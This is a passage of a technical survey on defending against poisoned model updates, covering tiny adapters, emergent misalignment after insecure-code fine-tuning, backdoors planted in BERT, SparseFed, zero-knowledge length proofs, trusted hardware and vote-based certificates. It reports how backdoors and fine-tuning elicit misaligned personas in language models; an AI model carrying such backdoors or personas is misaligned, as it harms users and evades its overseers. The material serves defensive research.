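Newer models need even fewer trained parameters. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze several language models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the layer's output. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full tuning, although its vectors contain only about 131,000 numbers. Across all their comparisons, scores with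 the vectors ranged from 6.9 points below full tuning to 7.9 points above it.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It finds the strongest directions in each frozen weight matrix and trains a few numbers that control how the layer recombines them. Many layers can share the same numbers. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) improved a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on the same kind of maths problems, and training 120 brought it to 95%.

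Part of this gain may come from the test setup, because the same model started at 88.2% in another of the paper's experiments. But training 13 parameters also raised the average score across six sets of harder maths problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion.

The training method also mattered. When Morris and colleagues taught the model to imitate worked solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, training 13 parameters raised its score to only 83%. They suggest that imitation requires a model to absorb many irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward carries less information but nearly all of it is useful.

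Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to store a course in mathematics, so the training must mostly bring out abilities the model already has. An attacker who wants to bring out something the model can already do may also need very little information. A small parameter budget does limit how much new information an update can store. For example, 208 bits can't encode every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers to more than 208 questions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's small size to prove limits on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. These limits apply to average performance, so they don't guarantee how the model will behave on a particular rare input.

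A small update can also change one behaviour a lot without much effect on others. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full tuning did, and scores in maths, science and coding stayed close to those of the original models. This change was beneficial, but it shows that ordinary test scores can stay almost the same even when a model's answers to one kind of request change greatly.

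### Does a lower rank mean less change?

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this directly in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained the model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code and counted the coherent answers that were misaligned. In earlier work, training on such code had led models to express misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity.

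| What they trained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| All parameters (average of four other runs) | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter caused the most widespread change. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too few parameters to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training relies on a harmful persona already in the model. With more parameters, the model can learn the skill separately from that persona.

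The pattern didn't appear in 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, and each rank in the table had only one training run. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank-32 training with other random seeds, one of five runs showed no effect. The learning rate also mattered. Training all the parameters doesn't prevent misalignment either, since doing so on openly harmful medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

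Other experiments found that a lower rank did reduce unwanted change. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, planted backdoors in BERT by adding a trigger to some of the training text. Rank-8 adapters resisted the backdoor up to 30% better than full tuning on some tasks, and resistance fell as the rank rose from 4 towards 512. But low ranks did worse when the attacker flipped training labels at random to damage overall accuracy. On one task, accuracy dropped significantly at ranks below 16. Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low ranks than for high ranks and full tuning, so rank may not explain all of the difference.

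Adapters also tend to preserve more of what a model already knows. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested models' earlier abilities after training on programming instructions, and found that a model with a rank-64 adapter scored 0.509, compared with 0.414 after full tuning. After training on maths, a rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full tuning, scoring 0.567 compared with 0.559. *SPQR* (2025) found that adapters weakened the safety of image generators less than full tuning did, and that the damage increased with rank.

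Other settings can matter more than rank. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested an adapter method designed to resist backdoors. Raising the rank to 64 made the backdoor only slightly more successful, but raising $\alpha$ to 128 increased its success rate to 69.2%. *CSULoRA* (2026) instead weakens the parts of a trained adapter that don't match directions associated with safe behaviour.

A lower rank is therefore a reasonable choice if the operator is mainly concerned that the model will forget earlier skills. An operator who wants to limit an attacker needs to test the lower rank on the actual model and the behaviour that matters, because the parameter count alone doesn't predict how well it will work.

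### SparseFed and the largest changes

The restrictions so far fix the trainable parameters in advance. SparseFed, the defence designed by Panda and colleagues, instead chooses a new set in every round, based on what all the clients send:

1. Each selected client trains as usual and clips its update.
2. The server averages the clipped updates and adds the result to a list of changes left over from earlier rounds.
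3. It applies the $k$ largest changes in the list to the global model, ignoring their signs when it compares sizes.
4. It sets those $k$ entries in the list to zero and carries the others forward.

Here is an example with three parameters, $k=1$ and a learning rate of 1. It leaves out momentum, which the full method also uses.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: average update | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
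| Applied to the model | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Carried forward | 0 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Round 2: average update | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Total with leftovers | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Applied to the model | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |

The idea is that honest clients mostly agree on which parameters need large changes, while a few attackers targeting different parameters can't make their changes large enough for the server to select. The server carries the unselected changes forward so that small, consistent ones can add up over time. Small malicious changes can add up in the same way, so the server may delay them rather than discard them.

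Panda and colleagues tested SparseFed in the same simulations in which clipping alone failed completely. The attackers sent identical updates and tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. For a handwriting task, with 35,000 devices, 1,000 of them malicious, they tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1. SparseFed did much better than clipping:

| Defence, all with clipping | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Clothing images | Handwriting |
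|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then takes their trimmed mean. In most of these simulations, each device had images from only one category, which puts rules that reject outliers at a disadvantage.

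SparseFed reduces accuracy more when $k$ is smaller. Without attackers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a network of about 7 million parameters was 87.0% with $k=50{,}000$ but 79.8% with $k=1{,}000$, compared with 88% for clipping alone and 90% for no defence. The paper's introduction says that SparseFed reduces accuracy by no more than 1%, which matches these figures only when the larger $k$ is compared with clipping alone. The main text gives $k=1{,}000$ for the photograph tasks, but an appendix gives 5,000 for most experiments, so it isn't clear how much accuracy was lost in achieving the low attack rates. The paper reports both attack success and ordinary accuracy for a separate run with 10,000 devices, 200 of them malicious. Compared with clipping alone, SparseFed reduced attack success from 66.0% to 5.6% and ordinary accuracy from 84.1% to 81.7%.

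SparseFed doesn't work without clipping. An attacker who can send an update of any length can make its changes the largest, so the server selects them. In a test with 10,000 devices and 100 attackers, the attackers changed the labels of all their target images when SparseFed ran without clipping, but failed when the clipping threshold was 3. Clipping forces attackers to choose between large changes to a few parameters and small changes to many, and the server rarely selects small changes.

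### What SparseFed's bound assumes

Panda and colleagues proved that the final model can differ from an unattacked one by at most

$$\Lambda\,(1+wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho+2\gamma)$$

$\Lambda$, $c$ and the limit on the attackers' push per round, $\rho$, are the same as in the bound for clipping. This bound replaces the total number of parameters, $d$, with $w$, the smaller of $2k$ and $d$. The $2k$ is there because the server might select one set of $k$ parameters with the attack and a completely different set without it. The new quantity $\gamma$ limits the difference between the combined update and the change that the server applies.

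With 7 million parameters, $k=1{,}000$, $\Lambda=10$ and $c=1/4$, replacing $d$ with $2k$ reduces the factor in front of the last bracket from about $10^{63}$ to $10^{28}$, which is still far too large to rule anything out.

The added $2\gamma$ can also be much larger than the attackers' own push. The appendix shows that

$$\gamma = 2L\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

where $L$ is the clipping threshold and $\omega$ is the largest share of the change that the server ever leaves out in a round. If $\omega$ is one half, $2\gamma$ is about 200 times the largest push that two attackers among 100 clients could make. Even with no attackers, when the two models are identical, the bound is above zero.

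The proof also relies on assumptions that are hard to check in a real system. Panda and colleagues calculated $c$ only for a one-layer network. An operator can estimate $\omega$ from sample updates, but the proof requires $\omega$ to hold in every round, including rounds with malicious updates. The robustness analysis doesn't cover momentum, which the experiments used.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for SparseFed than the bound is. On CIFAR-10, the absolute differences between the parameters of the poisoned and unattacked models added up to 31,000 with SparseFed and 73,000 with clipping alone.

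Attackers can also target parameters that honest clients rarely change. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that malicious changes to these parameters last longer, even when the server clips updates. Honest training therefore can't be relied on to erase a backdoor from whatever parameters remain trainable.

### Who has to enforce the restriction

If the app on the phone is the only thing that freezes parameters, an attacker who controls the phone can change them anyway, just as they can skip clipping done by the app. Freezing still limits an attacker who can only poison the training data.

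The restriction binds every client only if the server applies it to the updates it receives. For bias-only tuning, the server can accept 4,096 numbers for the example layer and add them only to the biases. For adapters, it can accept only matrices of the agreed shape, which fixes the rank. For sparse updates with a fixed choice of weights, it can zero any changes to the frozen weights. The server can do all of this without seeing any training data.

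The checks don't limit the size of the numbers, so the server still needs clipping. But clipping an adapter's update only indirectly limits the change to the layer, which depends on the product of $A$ and $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, both equal to 1, an update that raises each by 0.1 raises their product from 1 to 1.21, a change of 0.21. If both start at 10, the same update raises the product from 100 to 102.01, a change of 2.01. A fixed clipping threshold for $A$ and $B$ can therefore allow larger changes to the model as their values grow.

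A restriction that the server enforces gives no protection against the server itself. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, a malicious server planted advertisements in a question-answering model's responses and succeeded nearly 100% of the time with both full tuning and adapters. When a device tunes its own model, no server checks the update, and anyone who controls the device's software can also change the frozen parameters.

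The server can enforce freezing on the sum of the updates, which is a practical advantage over clipping. Setting an entry to zero in the sum has the same effect as setting it to zero in every update. SparseFed's selection of the largest changes also needs only the combined update, but clipping depends on the length of each separate one. In Panda and colleagues' algorithm, the devices do the clipping, so a malicious client could skip it, but their appendix assumes that the server enforces it.

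## Enforcing limits when the server cannot see the updates

Lycklama and colleagues point to attacks that reconstruct a client's training examples from its update alone. To prevent this, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The server can still freeze parameters by editing the sum, but it needs the individual updates to clip them or to apply most aggregation rules. To limit each client while preserving privacy, an operator can ask clients to prove that their updates are within the limit, or can have trusted hardware process the data where nobody can read it.

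### How masks hide an update

Suppose client A's update is the number 5 and client B's is 3. They agree on a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, which the server doesn't know. A adds it to get 67, and B subtracts it to get −59. Everyone's arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −59 becomes 41.

| | Client A | Client B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Mask | +62 | −62 | 0 |
| Number sent to the server | 67 | 41 | 108, which becomes 8 |

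The server learns the sum, 8, but can learn nothing more about either update from 67 and 41. With only two clients, B could subtract its own 3 from the sum to work out A's number, so real systems combine many more. In larger groups, each client shares masks with several others. Clients also give each other pieces of their secret keys, so the server can still remove the masks if a phone drops out.

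If B is malicious and uses 50 instead of 3, it sends 88 and the sum becomes 55. The server can't tell that anything is wrong with 88. Shrinking it would also shrink the mask, so the masks would no longer cancel.

The server could clip the sum to limit how far the model moves in a round, but one client could still control the direction. If 29 honest updates have length 1 and an attacker's has length 2,900, the sum points almost exactly where the attacker wants.

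Rules such as the median and Krum are even harder to apply to hidden updates. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that comparing just two hidden numbers takes a lot of computation, because the steps must be the same whatever the numbers are, or they would reveal something about them. Sorting millions of parameters requires a great many comparisons. Their own system avoids part of the problem by letting the server see the updates. To protect against a dishonest server, the system has it prove to outsiders that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates correctly, without revealing any update to them.

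### Proving that a hidden update is short

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to prove that its update is within a limit. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL, which adds such proofs to secure aggregation.

RoFL relies on commitments, which work somewhat like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a number, and the client can't change the number later. For a parameter change $w$ and a mask $r$, the commitment is the pair

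$$(g^{w}h^{r},\ g^{r})$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public values in a system of arithmetic in which multiplying is easy but recovering an exponent is generally infeasible. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, just as $g^5 \times g^3 = g^8$. A round works like this:

1. **Limit.** The server sets the limit from the median of the lengths that clients report, or from an update that it computes on public data. Clients don't have to prove the reported lengths, because a minority of false reports has little effect on the median.
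2. **Commitment.** Each client trains, clips its own update and rounds every entry to a small whole number, typically of 8 or 16 bits. It sends the server a commitment to each entry.
3. **Range proof.** The client proves that every entry lies within an allowed range. To limit the update's length as well, it commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is below the squared limit.
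4. **Check.** The server verifies the proofs, discards the update of any client whose proof fails, and checks that the masks cancel properly.
5. **Sum.** The server multiplies the commitments together and removes the combined mask, which leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. It can recover this exponent because the sum is a fairly small number.

The range proofs are necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. If everyone kept only two digits, as in the example above, the squares of the entries in the update (10, 1) would add up to 101, which becomes 1. An update of length about 10 would then pass as one of length 1. RoFL uses far more than two digits, but without the range proofs, a malicious client could exploit the same effect with a large enough entry.

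The server must also check the masks, because a client could prove that its update is small and then apply the wrong mask. If B kept its update of 3 but subtracted 52 instead of 62, the server's sum would be 18 instead of 8. RoFL detects this with the second half of each commitment, $g^r$. The server multiplies these halves to get $g$ raised to the sum of the masks that clients actually used, then compares the result with the value it should get if every mask is correct. If they differ, the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients.

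A valid proof shows only that an update's norm is within the limit. An attacker can still submit any update that meets the limit, so the proof gives the same protection as clipping by a server that can see the updates, and it has the same weakness on tail inputs.

### What RoFL's proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 entries, a client took 157 seconds to prove the length on a powerful cloud machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one with two processors. The client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. At that rate, a round with 6,500 phones would take a single server about 36 hours and require nearly 490 GB of uploads. An operator can divide the checking among many machines, but this doesn't reduce the work each phone has to do.

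Lycklama and colleagues also trained four complete models with 48 clients. These are the times per round:

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With proofs of length | With compression and proofs of length | With spot checks of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s | 20 s |
| Small photographs, smaller model | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 53 s | 38 s |
| Small photographs, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s (estimate) | 208 s | 131 s |
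| Text by Shakespeare | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s (estimate) | not tested | 1,114 s |

The proofs themselves hardly affected accuracy. The compression trains fewer parameters and uses a fixed formula to turn them into changes to the whole model. It cut the larger photograph model's trainable parameters from 273,000 to 40,000, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

Spot checks are faster because the server asks for range proofs on only a random sample of entries. It picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so they can't prepare for it. Lycklama and colleagues assumed that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of entries to exceed the limit, and chose a sample large enough to miss such an attack only once in 100 million tries. For 262,000 entries, the server checks about 1.4% of them. An attacker who pushed a single entry over the limit would escape detection more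 than 98% of the time.

Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. But in *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) criticise another system's spot checks because a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model. Their objection seems stronger, since a single extreme bias value can disable a small model like the toy keyboard.

Spot checks also can't enforce a limit on length, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around. They can limit only the size of each entry, which is a much looser constraint. If each of 262,000 entries can be as large as 0.01, the update's length can reach about 5.1.

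### Smaller proofs and fewer rounds

*ACORN* largely solved the problem of upload size. It uses one 256-bit commitment for the whole update, whereas RoFL sends a commitment for every entry. With 1,000 clients, about 262,000 entries and a limit on the size of each entry, each client sends roughly 1 MB with ACORN and over 51 MB with RoFL. ACORN's upload is almost the same size as in secure aggregation without any proof. Computation remains substantial, at just under 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 entries.

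ACORN has two versions. One stops when it detects cheating, so a single malicious client could keep interrupting training. The other identifies the cheaters and removes their updates from the sum. In this version, two clients that share a mask each commit to it. If their commitments differ, at least one of them is cheating, and the server uses several rounds of messages to identify who is.

These exchanges take time, and phones often lose their connection or stop charging partway. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Armadillo* that the version of ACORN that removes cheaters usually needs 9 to 13 exchanges for each sum. A protocol with 20 exchanges that can tolerate 15% of phones dropping out in total would fail if just 1% dropped out per exchange. Armadillo also removes cheaters but always needs three exchanges.

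Its length proof uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that an update $x$ has length at most $B$, the client finds whole numbers $a_1$ to $a_4$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_j^2 = B^2 - \|x\|^2$$

For the update (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the squared limit is 36 and the squared length is 25. The difference is 11, which is the sum of four squares, 9 + 1 + 1 + 0. For (5, 4), the squared length is 41, so the difference is −5, which cannot be a sum of squares. The client proves that the equation holds without revealing $x$ or the four numbers being squared, and separately proves that all of them are too small to wrap around.

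For an update with about 16,000 entries, a client took around 15 seconds to produce Armadillo's proofs on one core of a recent Apple processor. The client uploaded 660 KB, and the server needed about 15 milliseconds for each additional client. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider large language models out of scope. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, and point out that RoFL and ACORN claim privacy against a dishonest server without a formal proof that covers their input checks.

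*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses a more efficient method to limit the largest entry in a client's update, without a separate range proof for each entry. The client returns a masked multiple of its update, and the server checks the size of the result.

### Google's aggregation protocol of May 2026

In May 2026 Google announced a protocol that needs only one message from each contributing phone. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that earlier versions had limited use because phones had to stay online through several exchanges. In the new protocol, the server adds up encrypted contributions, and a small committee of devices helps it decrypt only the total. Google is using it to collect statistics on how well Android's on-device safety features work, rather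 than to train models.

The announcement describes no check on the numbers that phones submit. The protocol closely resembles *Willow*, an earlier design by Google researchers (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024). They explicitly left out input checks but believed that ACORN's techniques would be compatible.

In Willow, each client proves that it knows the key it used. In the version that protects against a dishonest server, a committee also verifies that the server added the contributions correctly and counted no client twice. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the committee's work. None of these checks limits poisoning, because a correct sum can still contain an outsized contribution.

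Google's protocol also uses trusted hardware, but each phone's contribution stays encrypted even inside it. The hardware therefore can't inspect individual contributions either.

### Letting trusted hardware read the data

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a known program on data the machine's operator cannot read. The processor keeps the program's memory separate from the rest of the machine and produces a signed fingerprint of the program. A phone, or a service acting for it, can check this fingerprint before releasing any data. The program works on unencrypted updates inside the hardware, so it can clip or compare them without proofs that take a lot of computation.

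Some systems, such as Meta's Papaya, use trusted hardware only to add up the updates that phones compute. Intel's OpenFL can also use it on the client, so the server can confirm which program produced an update before accepting it.

Google's keyboard system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, moves the training itself to the server:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key and a policy naming the exact program that may process its data. It checks that both the policy and the software managing the keys appear in a public log.
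2. It encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it.
3. The key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to hardware running an approved program.
4. That program selects data for each round, computes the gradients and updates the model. It can divide the work among several machines, after checking the software on each.
5. Google receives the trained model with noise added for privacy, but never sees the uploaded data.

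Daly and colleagues don't explicitly describe the clipping step. But their training method belongs to the same family as Google's earlier keyboard training, which clips each device's contribution before adding noise. In the new system, the server does this instead of the phone.

Because phones no longer have to train anything, many more can contribute. For the Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each. In 38 days, the old system included only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that became available. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but couldn't finish it.

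The program also controls how often it uses each phone's data. For an English model trained on 11.8 million uploads, it used each device at most 3 times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the old system, a device could take part up to 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new English model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. It took three weeks to train instead of two months, and its privacy budget, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one device's data, was a third as large. So far Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way, about 12 times the size of the largest model in the RoFL experiments. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware and faster communication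 between machines.

### What an attacker can still send

Clients that upload data instead of gradients can't send an arbitrary update. In the toy keyboard, client C could still upload corrupted data that leads to the update (−0.3, 0.3), but it couldn't submit the invented update (−6.3, 7.5). A compromised phone also can't skip the clipping or take part more often than the program allows. At the same clipping threshold, reducing the maximum number of uses from 8 to 3 more than halves the maximum distance one phone can directly push the model.

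These limits apply to each device, so they don't help much against an attacker who can register thousands of fake devices. A compromised phone could also upload text written to change the model, and Daly and colleagues describe no test of whether someone really typed the text that a phone sends.

The improvement over an enforced clipping limit may be modest, because data poisoning was often nearly as effective as model poisoning in the RoFL experiments once clipping was in place. The improvement over the old keyboard system is probably larger, because that system's clipping ran on the phone, and a compromised phone could ignore it.

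None of this has direct experimental support yet. Daly and colleagues argue for their system on grounds of privacy, speed and the number of phones it can include. They don't test any poisoning attacks and mention model poisoning only when describing OpenFL.

Outsiders also may not be able to inspect everything that affects the model. The main program is public, but while it runs it can load settings and private methods for processing each user's data. Auditors can check that these don't weaken the privacy guarantee, but that check doesn't establish whether they make the model easier to poison.

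### Weaknesses of trusted hardware

The security of the whole arrangement depends on the processor. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the design behind Google's system and list the attacks it doesn't cover:

- **Physical attacks.** Someone with access to the machine might intercept signals between its components or interfere with its power. They know of no defence against such attacks, but consider them very difficult to carry out.
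- **Side channels.** The timing of operations, the size of messages or the pattern of memory access can reveal something about the data, even though the data itself stays encrypted outside the processor.
- **Flaws in the processor or software.** A data-centre operator might be able to exploit these to get around the protection.

Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly discover new side channels and will probably find more. Their aggregation protocol therefore keeps individual contributions encrypted even inside trusted hardware.

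A flaw that only exposes data breaks the privacy guarantee, but the program keeps clipping updates, so the limit on poisoning still holds. If a flaw let an attacker alter the running program, they could switch the clipping off. Exploiting it would probably require access to the operator's servers or software, which is much harder to get than control of a few phones.

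## Proving that a prediction cannot change

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer to a particular input stays the same, whatever a given number of malicious clients do. Clipping, robust aggregation rules and frozen parameters restrict what attackers can do to the model's parameters, and even SparseFed's proof only bounds how far those parameters can move.

### What a certificate covers

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) give each test input a certified security level, the number of malicious clients that provably can't change its label. If an image has a level of 20, any 20 clients could corrupt their data, write their own updates and coordinate perfectly, and the image would still get the same label as if they had been honest. The level varies between inputs, so a clearly written 7 might have a level of 50 and a smudged one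 a level of zero.

A label that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose level is at least $m$. If a model gets 95 of 100 test images right and 80 of those have a level of 20 or more, its certified accuracy against 20 attackers is 80%. No attack by 20 clients can push its accuracy on the 100 images below 80%.

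Some certificates with similar names cover different attacks. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) assumes that all clients are honest and certifies that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, such as a slight rotation of a photograph. Other certificates hold only if an attacker has poisoned at most a certain number of training examples. Cao and colleagues point out that these don't work in federated learning, because one malicious client can poison any number of its own examples.

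A model trained with plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious, because that client can turn the model into any other model.

### Voting among many models

Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by training many models, each on a small random subset of the clients. Every model votes on an input's label, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. A malicious client can completely control the models it helped to train, but it has no influence on the others.

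Suppose there are $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, and each model uses $k$ clients. The share of possible subsets with no malicious client is $\binom{n-m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ clients from $n$. In the worst case, every other model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two votes, so the winner is safe if

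$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two labels' shares of the vote. The operator sees the votes only after any attack has happened, but the argument also works in reverse. If switching all the affected votes couldn't change the winner, the attackers can't have changed it already.

With 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, the size of the subsets makes a great difference:

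| Clients per model | Training images per model, at 60 per client | Models with no malicious client | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99.0% | 2 points |
| 10 | 600 | 90.4% | 19 points |
| 50 | 3,000 | 59.7% | 81 points |
| 100 | 6,000 | 34.7% | impossible |

With small subsets, a modest lead is enough to prove that a prediction cannot change, but each model learns from much less data and makes more mistakes. With subsets of 100, most subsets include an attacker, so no lead is large enough.

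There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 clients from 1,000, so nobody can train a model for each. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on randomly chosen subsets and used them to estimate the vote. They allowed a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set would be wrong.

On handwritten digits, with 10 clients per model, the certified accuracy was 88% against 20 malicious clients and reached zero at 61. It reached zero there because, even if all 500 models agree, the operator can conclude only that at least 96.8% of all possible models would agree, given the number of test images and the permitted error. That is enough to rule out a change by 60 malicious clients but not 61. Training 500 models instead of 100 raised the certified accuracy a lot, while going from 500 to 1,000 made little difference.

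In a second experiment, models identified what people were doing, such as walking or sitting, from their phones' sensors. The data came from only 30 people, which gives 435 possible pairs, so Cao and colleagues trained a model on every pair and didn't need to estimate anything. The certified accuracy reached zero with nine malicious clients, because more than half the pairs then included at least one of them.

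Differences between clients' data harmed this method less than they harm many robust aggregation rules. When most of a client's digits came from one or two categories, certified accuracy against 10 attackers was still 83%. Each model was less accurate, but their majority vote was often correct.

### Giving each client a single vote to corrupt

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a simpler version that puts each client in exactly one group. The server assigns groups by hashing each client's permanent user ID, so attackers can't move between groups after registering. Because $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ groups, they cannot overturn a lead of more than $2m$ votes. This guarantee is certain rather than very likely because it doesn't rely on an estimate.

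With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, this version certified 81% accuracy on digit images against 100 attackers when the training images were spread evenly across clients. The prediction for an image was certified only if it led by more than 200 votes, such as 351 to 149. When clients' data differed, the certified accuracy against 100 attackers was at most 74%.

The experiments also included small photographs and next-word prediction for 80,000 Reddit users. The photograph task had only 100 clients and 20 models. Fixed groups still worked at that size, but random subsets couldn't certify a prediction against a single attacker, because even a unanimous vote of 20 models is too small a sample for the required confidence.

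Voting protects against backdoors about as well as it protects ordinary accuracy. In *FLCert*'s tests, certified accuracy was similar on images with and without a trigger, since models trained only by honest clients hardly react to the trigger. The same should apply to tail inputs, where clipping is weak. If one malicious client mislabels an airline's planes, only its group's model learns the false label, and the other models label the planes using what they learned about planes in general. But if the only client with such pictures is honest and its labels are unusual, the other models still outvote its group's model.

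Training takes no more work than usual, because each client still helps to train just one model. In one comparison, a group's model took fewer than 100 rounds to converge, while a single model for everyone took about 1,000. But each prediction requires storing and running every model. If a keyboard model has 10 million parameters at 2 bytes each, 500 such models take up 10 GB, which is too much for most phones. *FLCert* proposes compressing the models and running them in parallel.

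Large populations are a bigger obstacle. With fixed groups, even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against more attackers than half the number of models. If attackers control 0.1% of 10 million phones, the operator would need at least 20,000 models to certify a prediction against those 10,000 phones.

Voting is more practical for a few organisations. The three US nuclear-security laboratories could each train a model alone, and no single laboratory could then change the result of a unanimous vote. But they would gain little from working together, because each model would be trained on only one laboratory's data.

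### From a privacy guarantee to an unchanged answer

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can alter the results of training, even if that person is an attacker. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) turned this limit into a robustness certificate in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

In pure differential privacy, the simplest form, changing one user's data can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the factor is about 1.65. Changing the data of $k$ users can multiply or divide the probability by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, because the bound applies once for each user.

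Suppose that without an attack the model gives its top answer an average confidence of $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$. With $k$ attackers, the top answer keeps at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1$ and the runner-up rises to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$. The top answer stays ahead if $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1 > e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$k < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

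With confidences of 0.9 and 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 2.89, so the certificate covers two attackers:

| Attackers | Top answer, at least | Runner-up, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Real systems use a slightly weaker form of privacy with a second number, $\delta$, which allows a small additional change in probability. The limit becomes

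$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_1(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{p_2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Setting $\delta$ to zero gives the simpler rule. With $\delta = 0.0029$, which Xie and colleagues used for 200 clients, the limit in the example falls only from 2.89 to 2.81.

The certificate needs a trusted server that clips every update and adds the noise, because a compromised phone could skip its own clipping.

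### An average over models that nobody releases

The confidence of 0.9 in the example is an average over all the models that training could produce. Private training adds random noise and usually selects clients at random, so repeating it gives a different model each time. With two attackers, the right answer would still have the highest average confidence, but the model the operator releases might predict a different answer.

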